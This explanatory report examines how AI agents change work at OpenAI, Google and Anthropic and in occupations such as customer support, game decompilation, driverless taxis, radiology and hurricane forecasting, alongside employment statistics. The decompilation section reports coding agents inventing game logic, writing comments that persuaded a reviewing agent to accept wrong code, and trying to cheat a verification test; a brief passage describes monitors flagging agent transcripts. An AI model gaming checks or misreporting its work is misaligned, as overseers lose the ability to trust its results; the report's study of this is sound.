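In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median was near zero in February and about $600 in late August, and guesses that early access to a new model caused the jump. EconoTimes adds that a switch to more expensive models can raise the figure even if researchers delegate no more work.

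Few employers could afford $2,400 of AI use per person per day. If labor costs $100 an hour, an employer paying list prices would need to save 24 hours of work, or three eight-hour days, per person per day to break even. OpenAI doesn't have to pay itself the list price, which is another way its researchers have unusually good conditions.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. This figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean the agents were equal to 5.7 extra researchers. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed task adds a full workday to the total, while one that finishes a day's work in an hour adds an eighth of one.

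OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Someone willing to cut a team from ten people to six must think that six people with agents can do as much as ten without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

That figure is probably too high. If computing power limits a team's research, cutting the team from ten people to six while keeping all its computers would reduce its output by less than 40%, even without agents. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. And even if the respondents are right, dismissing 40% of OpenAI's researchers would slow its research to the pace it would have had with a full staff and no agents.

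The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that humans are "still central to AI development".

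### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

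The other 12% of changes may be a much smaller share of the labor. If, out of every 100 changes, the 12 that agents make alone would each have taken a person 15 minutes and the other 88 would each have taken three hours, those 12 would account for only about 1% of the hours.

Anthropic avoids this problem by weighting tasks according to the human time they take. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution on a six-level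 scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. For example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

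An index based on levels can rise much faster than the AI's contribution. If Claude's share of the work on every task rose from 45% to 55%, the share of tasks where it did most of the work would jump from zero to 100%. The increase since February is probably real, because Claude models improved a lot over those months, but it doesn't mean Claude now does 26 times as much of the work. Claude also helped rate itself, and its ratings could be too generous.

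The three companies' headline figures measure different things:

| Company | What it counts | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks given to agents, by estimated human time | Success without human intervention | 46% at 2–4 hours, 35% at 4–8 hours |
| Google | Code changes | No person steers or contributes | About 12% |
| Anthropic | All AI research and development, weighted by human time | AI does most of the task under supervision | 26% |

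The three companies' measures could count the same piece of work differently. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a program, corrects it once and accepts the result. By OpenAI's measure, the agent did not succeed unassisted. By Google's, a person steered the change. By Anthropic's, the AI probably led the task. If all of a company's work went this way, it would report 0%, 0% and probably 100%. OpenAI's measure leaves out everything its researchers never delegated, so the 46% is not a share of all their work.

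Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much checking people can leave to automated monitors. The monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. However, these monitors mainly look for dangerous behavior, so a wrong number in an analysis would not trigger them and somebody would still have to find it.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

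Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already disputed the idea of rapid AI self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared the internal data with the horizons that benchmarks would suggest. He estimated those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. All his figures are for an 80% success rate.

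| Horizon compared with the internal one | Multiple of OpenAI's | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from ECI for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Estimated from ECI for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these multiples gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that benchmark-based forecasts are badly misleading.

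The comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, adds a separate error, because the scenario was ahead of the benchmarks themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, which they later raised to 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd and Naam can both be right, since AI can improve faster than people expected and still do much worse at real work than on benchmarks.

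Naam responds to three objections. The first is that ECI might be the wrong index, because it estimates a model's horizon instead of measuring it. METR's results allow a rough check of those estimates. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week, the logistic curves described earlier imply an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Naam's estimate for OpenAI's matching models is about 6.6 hours, within that range. His estimate for the best models, 26.7 hours, is well above it, so the multiples of 133 and 177 are probably too high.

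The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and Anthropic made METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such a lead could help explain why the multiples are about four times higher for the best models than for matching models. But it can't explain the multiple of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with benchmark estimates for matching models.

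Third, researchers may delegate some impossible tasks, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or making a bad idea work, whereas benchmark developers try to include only tasks that someone can complete. If 21% of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length.

Impossible tasks could account for part of the gap, but they would have to be implausibly common to account for most of it. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October success rates, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes. If half were impossible, it would be about 4.5 hours, still short of the 6.6 hours estimated from ECI.

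The gap is smaller at 50% success. The same curve gives an internal 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, and a working week is 18 times as long. Stricter standards could explain much of that gap, since in METR's code review study, using maintainers' judgments alone made Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon about seven times shorter. Human intervention probably also adds to the gap. An agent that makes a mistake on a benchmark has time to recover, but during internal use a researcher who sees the mistake may correct it at once, so the task no longer counts as an unassisted success.

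### Whether the gap is widening

Naam also claims that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates are a partial test of this claim. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

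The number of doublings can be estimated from the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

doublings = ln(factor by which the odds rose) / ln(factor by which the odds fall when a task is twice as long)

Between March and October, the odds rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. The odds on the shorter tasks were twice those on the longer ones in March, and 1.6 times as high by October.

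| Tasks | Doubling time using March's factor | Doubling time using October's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 4.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 3.8 months | 2.5 months |

With a separate curve fitted to each month, the 50% horizon grew from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. So the internal horizon doubled roughly every three to five months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months and to the 2025 benchmark doubling time of about 135 days reported by ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

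At these rates, the gap between the internal and benchmark horizons at 50% success could have narrowed by about a quarter over the seven months or widened by about half. The internal horizon can be far shorter than the benchmark horizon and still grow about as fast.

The data fit Naam's claim better at 80% success. In the fitted curves, the internal 80% horizon rises from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, which would mean a doubling time of 19 months. But this result is fragile, because 80% is far above any of the four success rates. If the October rate on the longer tasks were 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, with a doubling time of less than five months. The changing task mix could easily cause an error of that size.

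Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. Agents will reach today's benchmark level on real tasks in about a year and a half if internal 80% horizons double every 3.6 months, or in about eight years if they double every 19 months.

### Whether the companies need fewer people

There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has cut hiring of researchers or engineers because of agents. OpenAI has added people in at least one area, safety and alignment. Its estimate of the work going into that area rose by 77% from January to September, which the company linked to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

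Technical support is the clearest case of agents taking over work that OpenAI's staff used to do for each other. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents. OpenAI also found fewer requests in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for help. One team stopped its office hours, but the agents didn't replace anyone's job there because the team used the time to improve its systems.

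More bottlenecks may appear as agents improve. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August.

A company racing to build better AI can use almost any amount of extra research, so it has good reason to keep its researchers even if each gets twice as much done. The lack of job cuts at these three companies is therefore weak evidence about employers who need only a fixed amount of work, such as one set of accounts a month.

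## Cases of AI deployed in particular occupations

Most employers, unlike AI companies, need only a limited number of questions answered, scans read or taxi rides given. In the five cases below, AI has taken over work that people did a few years ago, and the effects on those people have been very different. The cases also differ in how well the AI performs, how much harm an error does, how easily someone can check the result, and which tasks people still do.

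### Customer support at Klarna and L'Oréal

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two-thirds of the company's total. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. That number was only an estimate of how many people the same chats would have kept busy, but Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, reports it as the number of employees Klarna dismissed. Klarna also bought much of its support from outside companies, whose agents were never on its payroll.

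Each of the 700 agents would have had to handle about 20 chats per working hour to reach 2.3 million a month. That is possible only if agents handle several chats at once or most questions are simple. So the assistant's share of the total work was probably smaller than its share of the chats.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using the assistant, although many news reports treated the change as a reversal. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, while an analyst said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Growth in the number of customers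 could explain the 22% increase from 700 agents to 853, even if the assistant took over no new kinds of question.

Klarna's own workforce also fell, from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, while quarterly revenue rose from $433 million to $903 million, according to Computer Weekly. Revenue per employee therefore almost quadrupled. Klarna mostly let people leave without replacing them and had AI take on their work. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, so the figures don't show how many of the job losses were due to AI.

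Klarna has kept growing since returning to human agents. Klarna (2026) reported that, compared with a year earlier, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 rose 27% to $1.042 billion and adjusted operating income more than tripled to $91 million. Chum reported in August that Klarna still needed human experts for complicated cases.

PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes how support advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a request to an AI instead. Shoppers at two of its brands can also use AI to track orders and get answers. If the 64% time saving applied to every case, L'Oréal could handle the same number of cases with 36% of the adviser hours, or 2.8 times as many cases with the same staff, but the saving alone doesn't show which it chose.

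Most mistakes in customer support do little harm, and the customer often notices them, so a company can use an AI assistant that sometimes fails as long as a person is available to take over. But customers who give up may never complain, so the company can save money on support for months before it notices that the service has become worse.

### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Video games are distributed as machine code, which people can hardly read. Hobbyists rebuild readable source code from it so they can modify the game or run it on new devices. This used to take a group of volunteers years for a game of moderate size. In October, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked such projects, was closing because AI had made the work so easy.

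Coding agents quickly became better at decompiling games. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis found earlier agents useful for spotting patterns but wrote that relying on the agents alone "won't get you far". The administrator of decomp.dev now considers recent models such as GPT-6 Astra much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, though they still benefit from human guidance and code review.

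An AI agent can work on decompiling a game for hours without anyone reading its work, in large part because a program can check the result. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that many decompilation projects aim for source code that produces exactly the same machine code as the original game. A program can compare the two versions byte by byte, and the agent can try again if they differ.

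In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Maurice Heumann (2026) describes rebuilding a first-person shooter with three AI agents writing code and a fourth reviewing it. After a month, the agents had covered about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was easy to read. But much of the code was wrong, because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewing agent had accepted many of these changes because the other agents had written comments justifying them.

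Heumann's team then built an automatic test that compared each rebuilt function (a small unit of code) with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents at first tried to cheat the test. By October, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Those that didn't match could still work correctly, since different machine code can do the same thing. Heumann said the game was fully playable.

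Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. At $100 an hour, $200,000 pays for 2,000 hours of human work, about one person-year. Even at the higher price, AI would be cheaper than paying a team for several years.

People still chose the goal, built the test and spent much of the first month improving the agents' instructions. The agents tended to lose focus, so the team had them reread those instructions every hour. Some other projects that AI finished this year relied on five or six years of volunteers' work, so AI's speed on the final part doesn't show how fast it could have done the whole project.

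None of these volunteers lost wages, so AI replaced human effort here but not paid labor. The volunteers did lose some of their reason to take part. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that people used AI to finish others' projects without contributing to them and rushed out versions that barely worked.

The same kind of check could work for paid projects. TechSpot gives the example of old banking software, where a company can compare the new program's output with the old one's. An accounting firm that replaces its ledger program could likewise run both versions on past months' records and look for differences.

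### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi's error can kill someone within seconds, before anyone can check its work. Human drivers make fatal errors so rarely that showing a machine is as safe takes an enormous amount of driving.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, which at 25 miles per hour is one death in 3.7 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at that speed would need about 12 years. The same calculation gives about 600 clean audits for a failure rate of 0.5%.

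Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. The project gave a blind man a ride alone on public roads in 2015, but did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in the Phoenix area. For several years its cars could complete most trips, but the company still paid someone to sit behind the wheel in case the car made a rare mistake.

One such mistake could also end a business. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in 2024. Regulators forced the immediate stop, but they acted after the technology had failed.

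Waymo's safety record has since become strong. In a 2025 company study, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Those trips covered too few miles to compare death rates with much confidence, but a larger fleet collects evidence much faster. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months.

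Driverless cars still require some human labor. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, who helped the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 people were on duty at any time to advise its fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. They respond when a car requests help with a confusing situation, while the car continues to drive itself.

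Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. Operating the same 3,000 cars with human drivers for half the hours in a week would take about 6,300 people. Remote advice therefore takes around 5% as much labor as driving would. This leaves out the work of cleaning, charging, repairing and recovering the cars, some of which taxi drivers do themselves. It also doesn't mean that 6,300 drivers lost their jobs, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or taken a bus.

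### Radiology

Radiologists interpret medical scans. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still compete to hire radiologists.

AI soon did well at parts of radiologists' work. In 2017, a Stanford team reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But pneumonia is only one finding on one kind of scan, and Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a similar program often did worse on X-rays from hospitals whose images it had not trained on.

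In 2025, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology, 4% more than the year before, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

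The tools' limits explain part of this. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, supervise scans, talk to patients and teach. Even an AI that read images perfectly and needed no checking would save at most 36% of their hours. If the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, a 56% increase in scans would cancel the saving.

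Rising demand for scans is another reason AI may not replace radiologists. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, radiologists could read scans faster, and doctors ordered more of them. Better AI could increase demand again by making readings cheaper.

Law and liability also keep doctors involved in reading scans. US rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), however accurate the software is. A doctor who signs a report can be sued for a missed cancer, so they have a reason to check the scan even after an AI has read it. In the earlier cost model, an error this expensive makes checking worthwhile even when failures are rare.

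The same kind of tool can save labor under different rules, as it did in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) had AI estimate each woman's risk, and only one radiologist read the low-risk scans. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. In the US, mammograms usually have only one reader, so a similar saving would require removing that reader.

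The Swedish result suggests that regulation and liability hold back at least some replacement that the tools already allow. But it concerns only one screening test, so it doesn't show that AI could do the rest of a radiologist's job if the rules changed.

### Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center updates its official forecast of a hurricane's path and strength every six hours. In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted paths better than the center did. Michael Lowry's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that through 6 September the model's lead over the center reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The model had also beaten the center at most forecast ranges in 2025. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) found that the model's three-day forecasts of past storms were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

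Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). The center's blend of several models predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

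The center doesn't publish the AI's path forecast unchanged, even though doing so would be more accurate on average, partly because an evacuation is hard to reverse. Models can shift their forecasts sharply every few hours, so forecasters give up some accuracy to keep the official forecast steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

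Keeping forecasts steady is a weak reason on its own to keep human forecasters, since software could average the last few AI forecasts. Other parts of the job are harder to automate. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure and decide which models to trust for that storm. The choice of model matters because in 2025 the European weather center's AI model predicted storms' paths well but predicted their strength less accurately than simple historical averages did.

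Forecasters also turn a predicted path into warnings about specific dangers. WHQR (2026) reports that local weather offices take over issuing warnings, including those for flooding and tornadoes, as a hurricane approaches land. Google DeepMind refers the public to official agencies for warnings. Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, so a bad warning can be deadly. Forecasters can check a forecast against what the storm did, but by then it is too late to correct the warning.

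The number of forecasters' jobs is a poor measure of AI's effect here. The National Weather Service, which includes the center, lost more than 600 employees in 2025, about 15% of its staff, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. The losses came from government-wide cuts, so they don't show that AI replaced these workers. The service has been hiring again. Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*, reported in June that it had filled about 274 of 450 approved posts and was still more than 300 people below its level at the start of 2025.

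Losing staff could make weather models worse, because the models depend on data from weather balloons and some offices launched fewer balloons after the cuts. One retired meteorologist found that the service's global model had become less accurate between 2024 and 2025, though the agency says there is no evidence that the balloon changes caused an overall decline.

### What the comparison suggests

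| Case | AI performance | Cost of an error | How people find errors | Work left to people | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Handles most simple questions | Usually small | Customers complain | Complicated cases | Fewer agents needed at Klarna |
| Game source code | Most functions match exactly | Small | Automatic comparison | Goals, tests and review | None, as the work was unpaid |
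| Driverless taxis | Fewer serious crashes than people | Injury or death | Millions of miles of driving | Remote advice and upkeep | No driver in the car |
| Radiology | Matches specialists on some findings | Missed disease | Second reading or later illness | Most of the job | More posts and higher pay |
| Hurricane forecasts | Better paths, similar strength | Deaths or needless evacuations | The storm's actual path | Live data and warnings | No known cuts due to AI |

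How well AI compares with people is a poor guide to whether it replaces them. DeepMind's model predicts storm paths better than the world's leading forecasters, but that is only one part of their job. Klarna's assistant gave worse service than people in some cases, yet the company needed fewer human agents because it could separate simple questions from hard ones. A taxi driver's main task is driving, so once cars could drive themselves safely enough, there was little other work that required a driver.

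The risk of serious errors delays replacement but doesn't always prevent it. Waymo took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, partly because it had to prove how rare its errors were. Game code went from hard to easy for AI in about a year because a free test could find the errors. Radiology might still change slowly, as driving did, or quickly, as game code did. If AI learned the rest of the job and the law allowed it to work alone, the current shortage of radiologists would not protect their jobs.

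Five cases can't distinguish between these explanations, because the jobs differ in many ways at once. They also can't show how common each outcome is, because these five are well known for something surprising, such as a failed prediction or a company replacing hundreds of agents. An employer that quietly stops hiring, or buys an AI tool that nobody uses, rarely makes the news. How a case is classified also depends on the date. In 2019, driverless taxis would have looked like a case in which the worker stays.

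Even a random sample of five occupations would provide little information about occupations in general. If AI had replaced much of the paid labor in two of the five, the share of all occupations where it had done so could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

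## Employment and wage statistics

National statistics include the ordinary employers that case studies miss. If AI were replacing labor on a large scale, employers would hire fewer people, dismiss more workers or cut hours. Output per hour would rise, and wages might fall, although they can rise for the workers who remain. These changes can also happen for other reasons. Employers hire less when interest rates rise, and output per hour rises when AI helps people produce more without replacing anyone.

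Hiring will probably change first, because leaving a vacancy open is easier than dismissing someone. Suppose a company employs 100 bookkeepers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and it cuts the number of replacements it hires from ten a year to five. Hiring halves at once, but the company still has 95 bookkeepers after one year and about 80 after five, without any layoffs.

### Why layoff announcements say little

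Layoff announcements miss such a decline. They also record the reason a company gives, which may not be the real one. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI computing, and AI would then be the reason for the layoffs even though it hadn't done anyone's work.

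Job cuts attributed to AI have risen, but from a very low level. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 17,375 explicitly linked to AI in the first nine months of 2025, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). By comparison, US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. In the first quarter of 2026, US technology companies announced 81,747 layoffs and cited AI for nearly half, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, which also quotes an analyst who objects that automation has become a catch-all excuse.

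### Young workers in US payroll records

Payroll records show whom companies employ. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of these records, compares jobs with high and low exposure to AI using data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the study to June 2026. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It overrepresents large firms and manufacturing.

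The 2025 versions emphasized a statistical model that compared how employment in more and less exposed jobs changed at the same firm over the same period. If a bank froze all its hiring after a bad year, both kinds of job would shrink, and the model would exclude the decline they had in common. The model estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs by July 2025, and by 16% by September.

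The 2026 revision leads with a simpler figure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 16%, because it uses a different method. By the simpler method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

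Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. If AI caused the gap, it has so far changed whom employers hire much more than how many people they employ.

The gap came from companies hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022. Base pay changed little, but the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which employers might use to adjust the pay of well-paid staff.

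Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, but did not fall in the same way where people mainly use AI as a collaborator. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which new graduates have, than knowledge gained through experience.

### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. Any of these could have reduced hiring of young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusting for differences between occupations. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

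| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Higher interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. They hurt industries such as construction, which has low exposure to AI, so if anything they should have narrowed the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs.

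Earlier over-hiring explains only part of the decline. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed that rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations made little difference to the decline.

The evidence conflicts on how much of AI's apparent effect is due to remote work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used job postings and professional profiles from social media and found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with payroll data and still found a link with AI exposure.

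Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the data no longer rule out a gap of zero. The education adjustment is the hardest to judge because the right choice depends on why graduates are struggling. Adjusting is right if something else hurt them, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it removes part of AI's real effect if they are vulnerable because AI can do what they learned in college. Education can't be the whole explanation, because even among occupations that few graduates enter, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

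The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from −6 to +1, and 13 points in the payroll data. The results from the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differed most for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents account for part of the difference.

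### Chatbot users in Denmark

The payroll study has data on which jobs AI could affect but not on which firms use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) fills this gap for Denmark by linking surveys to government records of pay, hours and occupation. The late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support specialists. The records run to December 2024.

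Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces without encouragement, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay changed after the release and found no difference. Their confidence intervals exclude average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction over the first two years. Even daily users and people who reported saving over an hour a day had no detectable change in earnings.

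Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also stayed within 2% of their previous level. Early-career workers' share of employment had fallen in several exposed occupations, as in the US, but it fell no faster at these workplaces than at others. The confidence interval excludes a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

That limit is tight, but it doesn't rule out some effect. Across all workplaces, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 points from around 8%. If the share had fallen by the full third of a point at each workplace that encouraged chatbots (43% of the total), the overall share would have fallen by 0.14 points, almost a quarter of the actual decline.

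The lack of a measured effect on hours is also unsurprising, because most people saved little time. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. If each of them saved one hour of a 7.4-hour day and nobody else saved any, the average saving would be 2.6%. Even if employers shortened hours by that full amount, the reduction would barely exceed the study's 2% limit. Employers mostly didn't shorten hours this way, since 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

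The study can't detect effects that are the same for users and non-users. If every accounting firm stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work, firms with and without chatbots would look the same. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the early-career decline. Almost no non-users reported that AI had affected their pay, which Humlum and Vestergaard take as evidence that it had little effect. But people already in a job may not notice that their employer has stopped recruiting.

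### What the 2026 data add

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* argues that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the most vulnerable occupations. The Lab's first report, in October 2025, found that the shares were changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was widespread, according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

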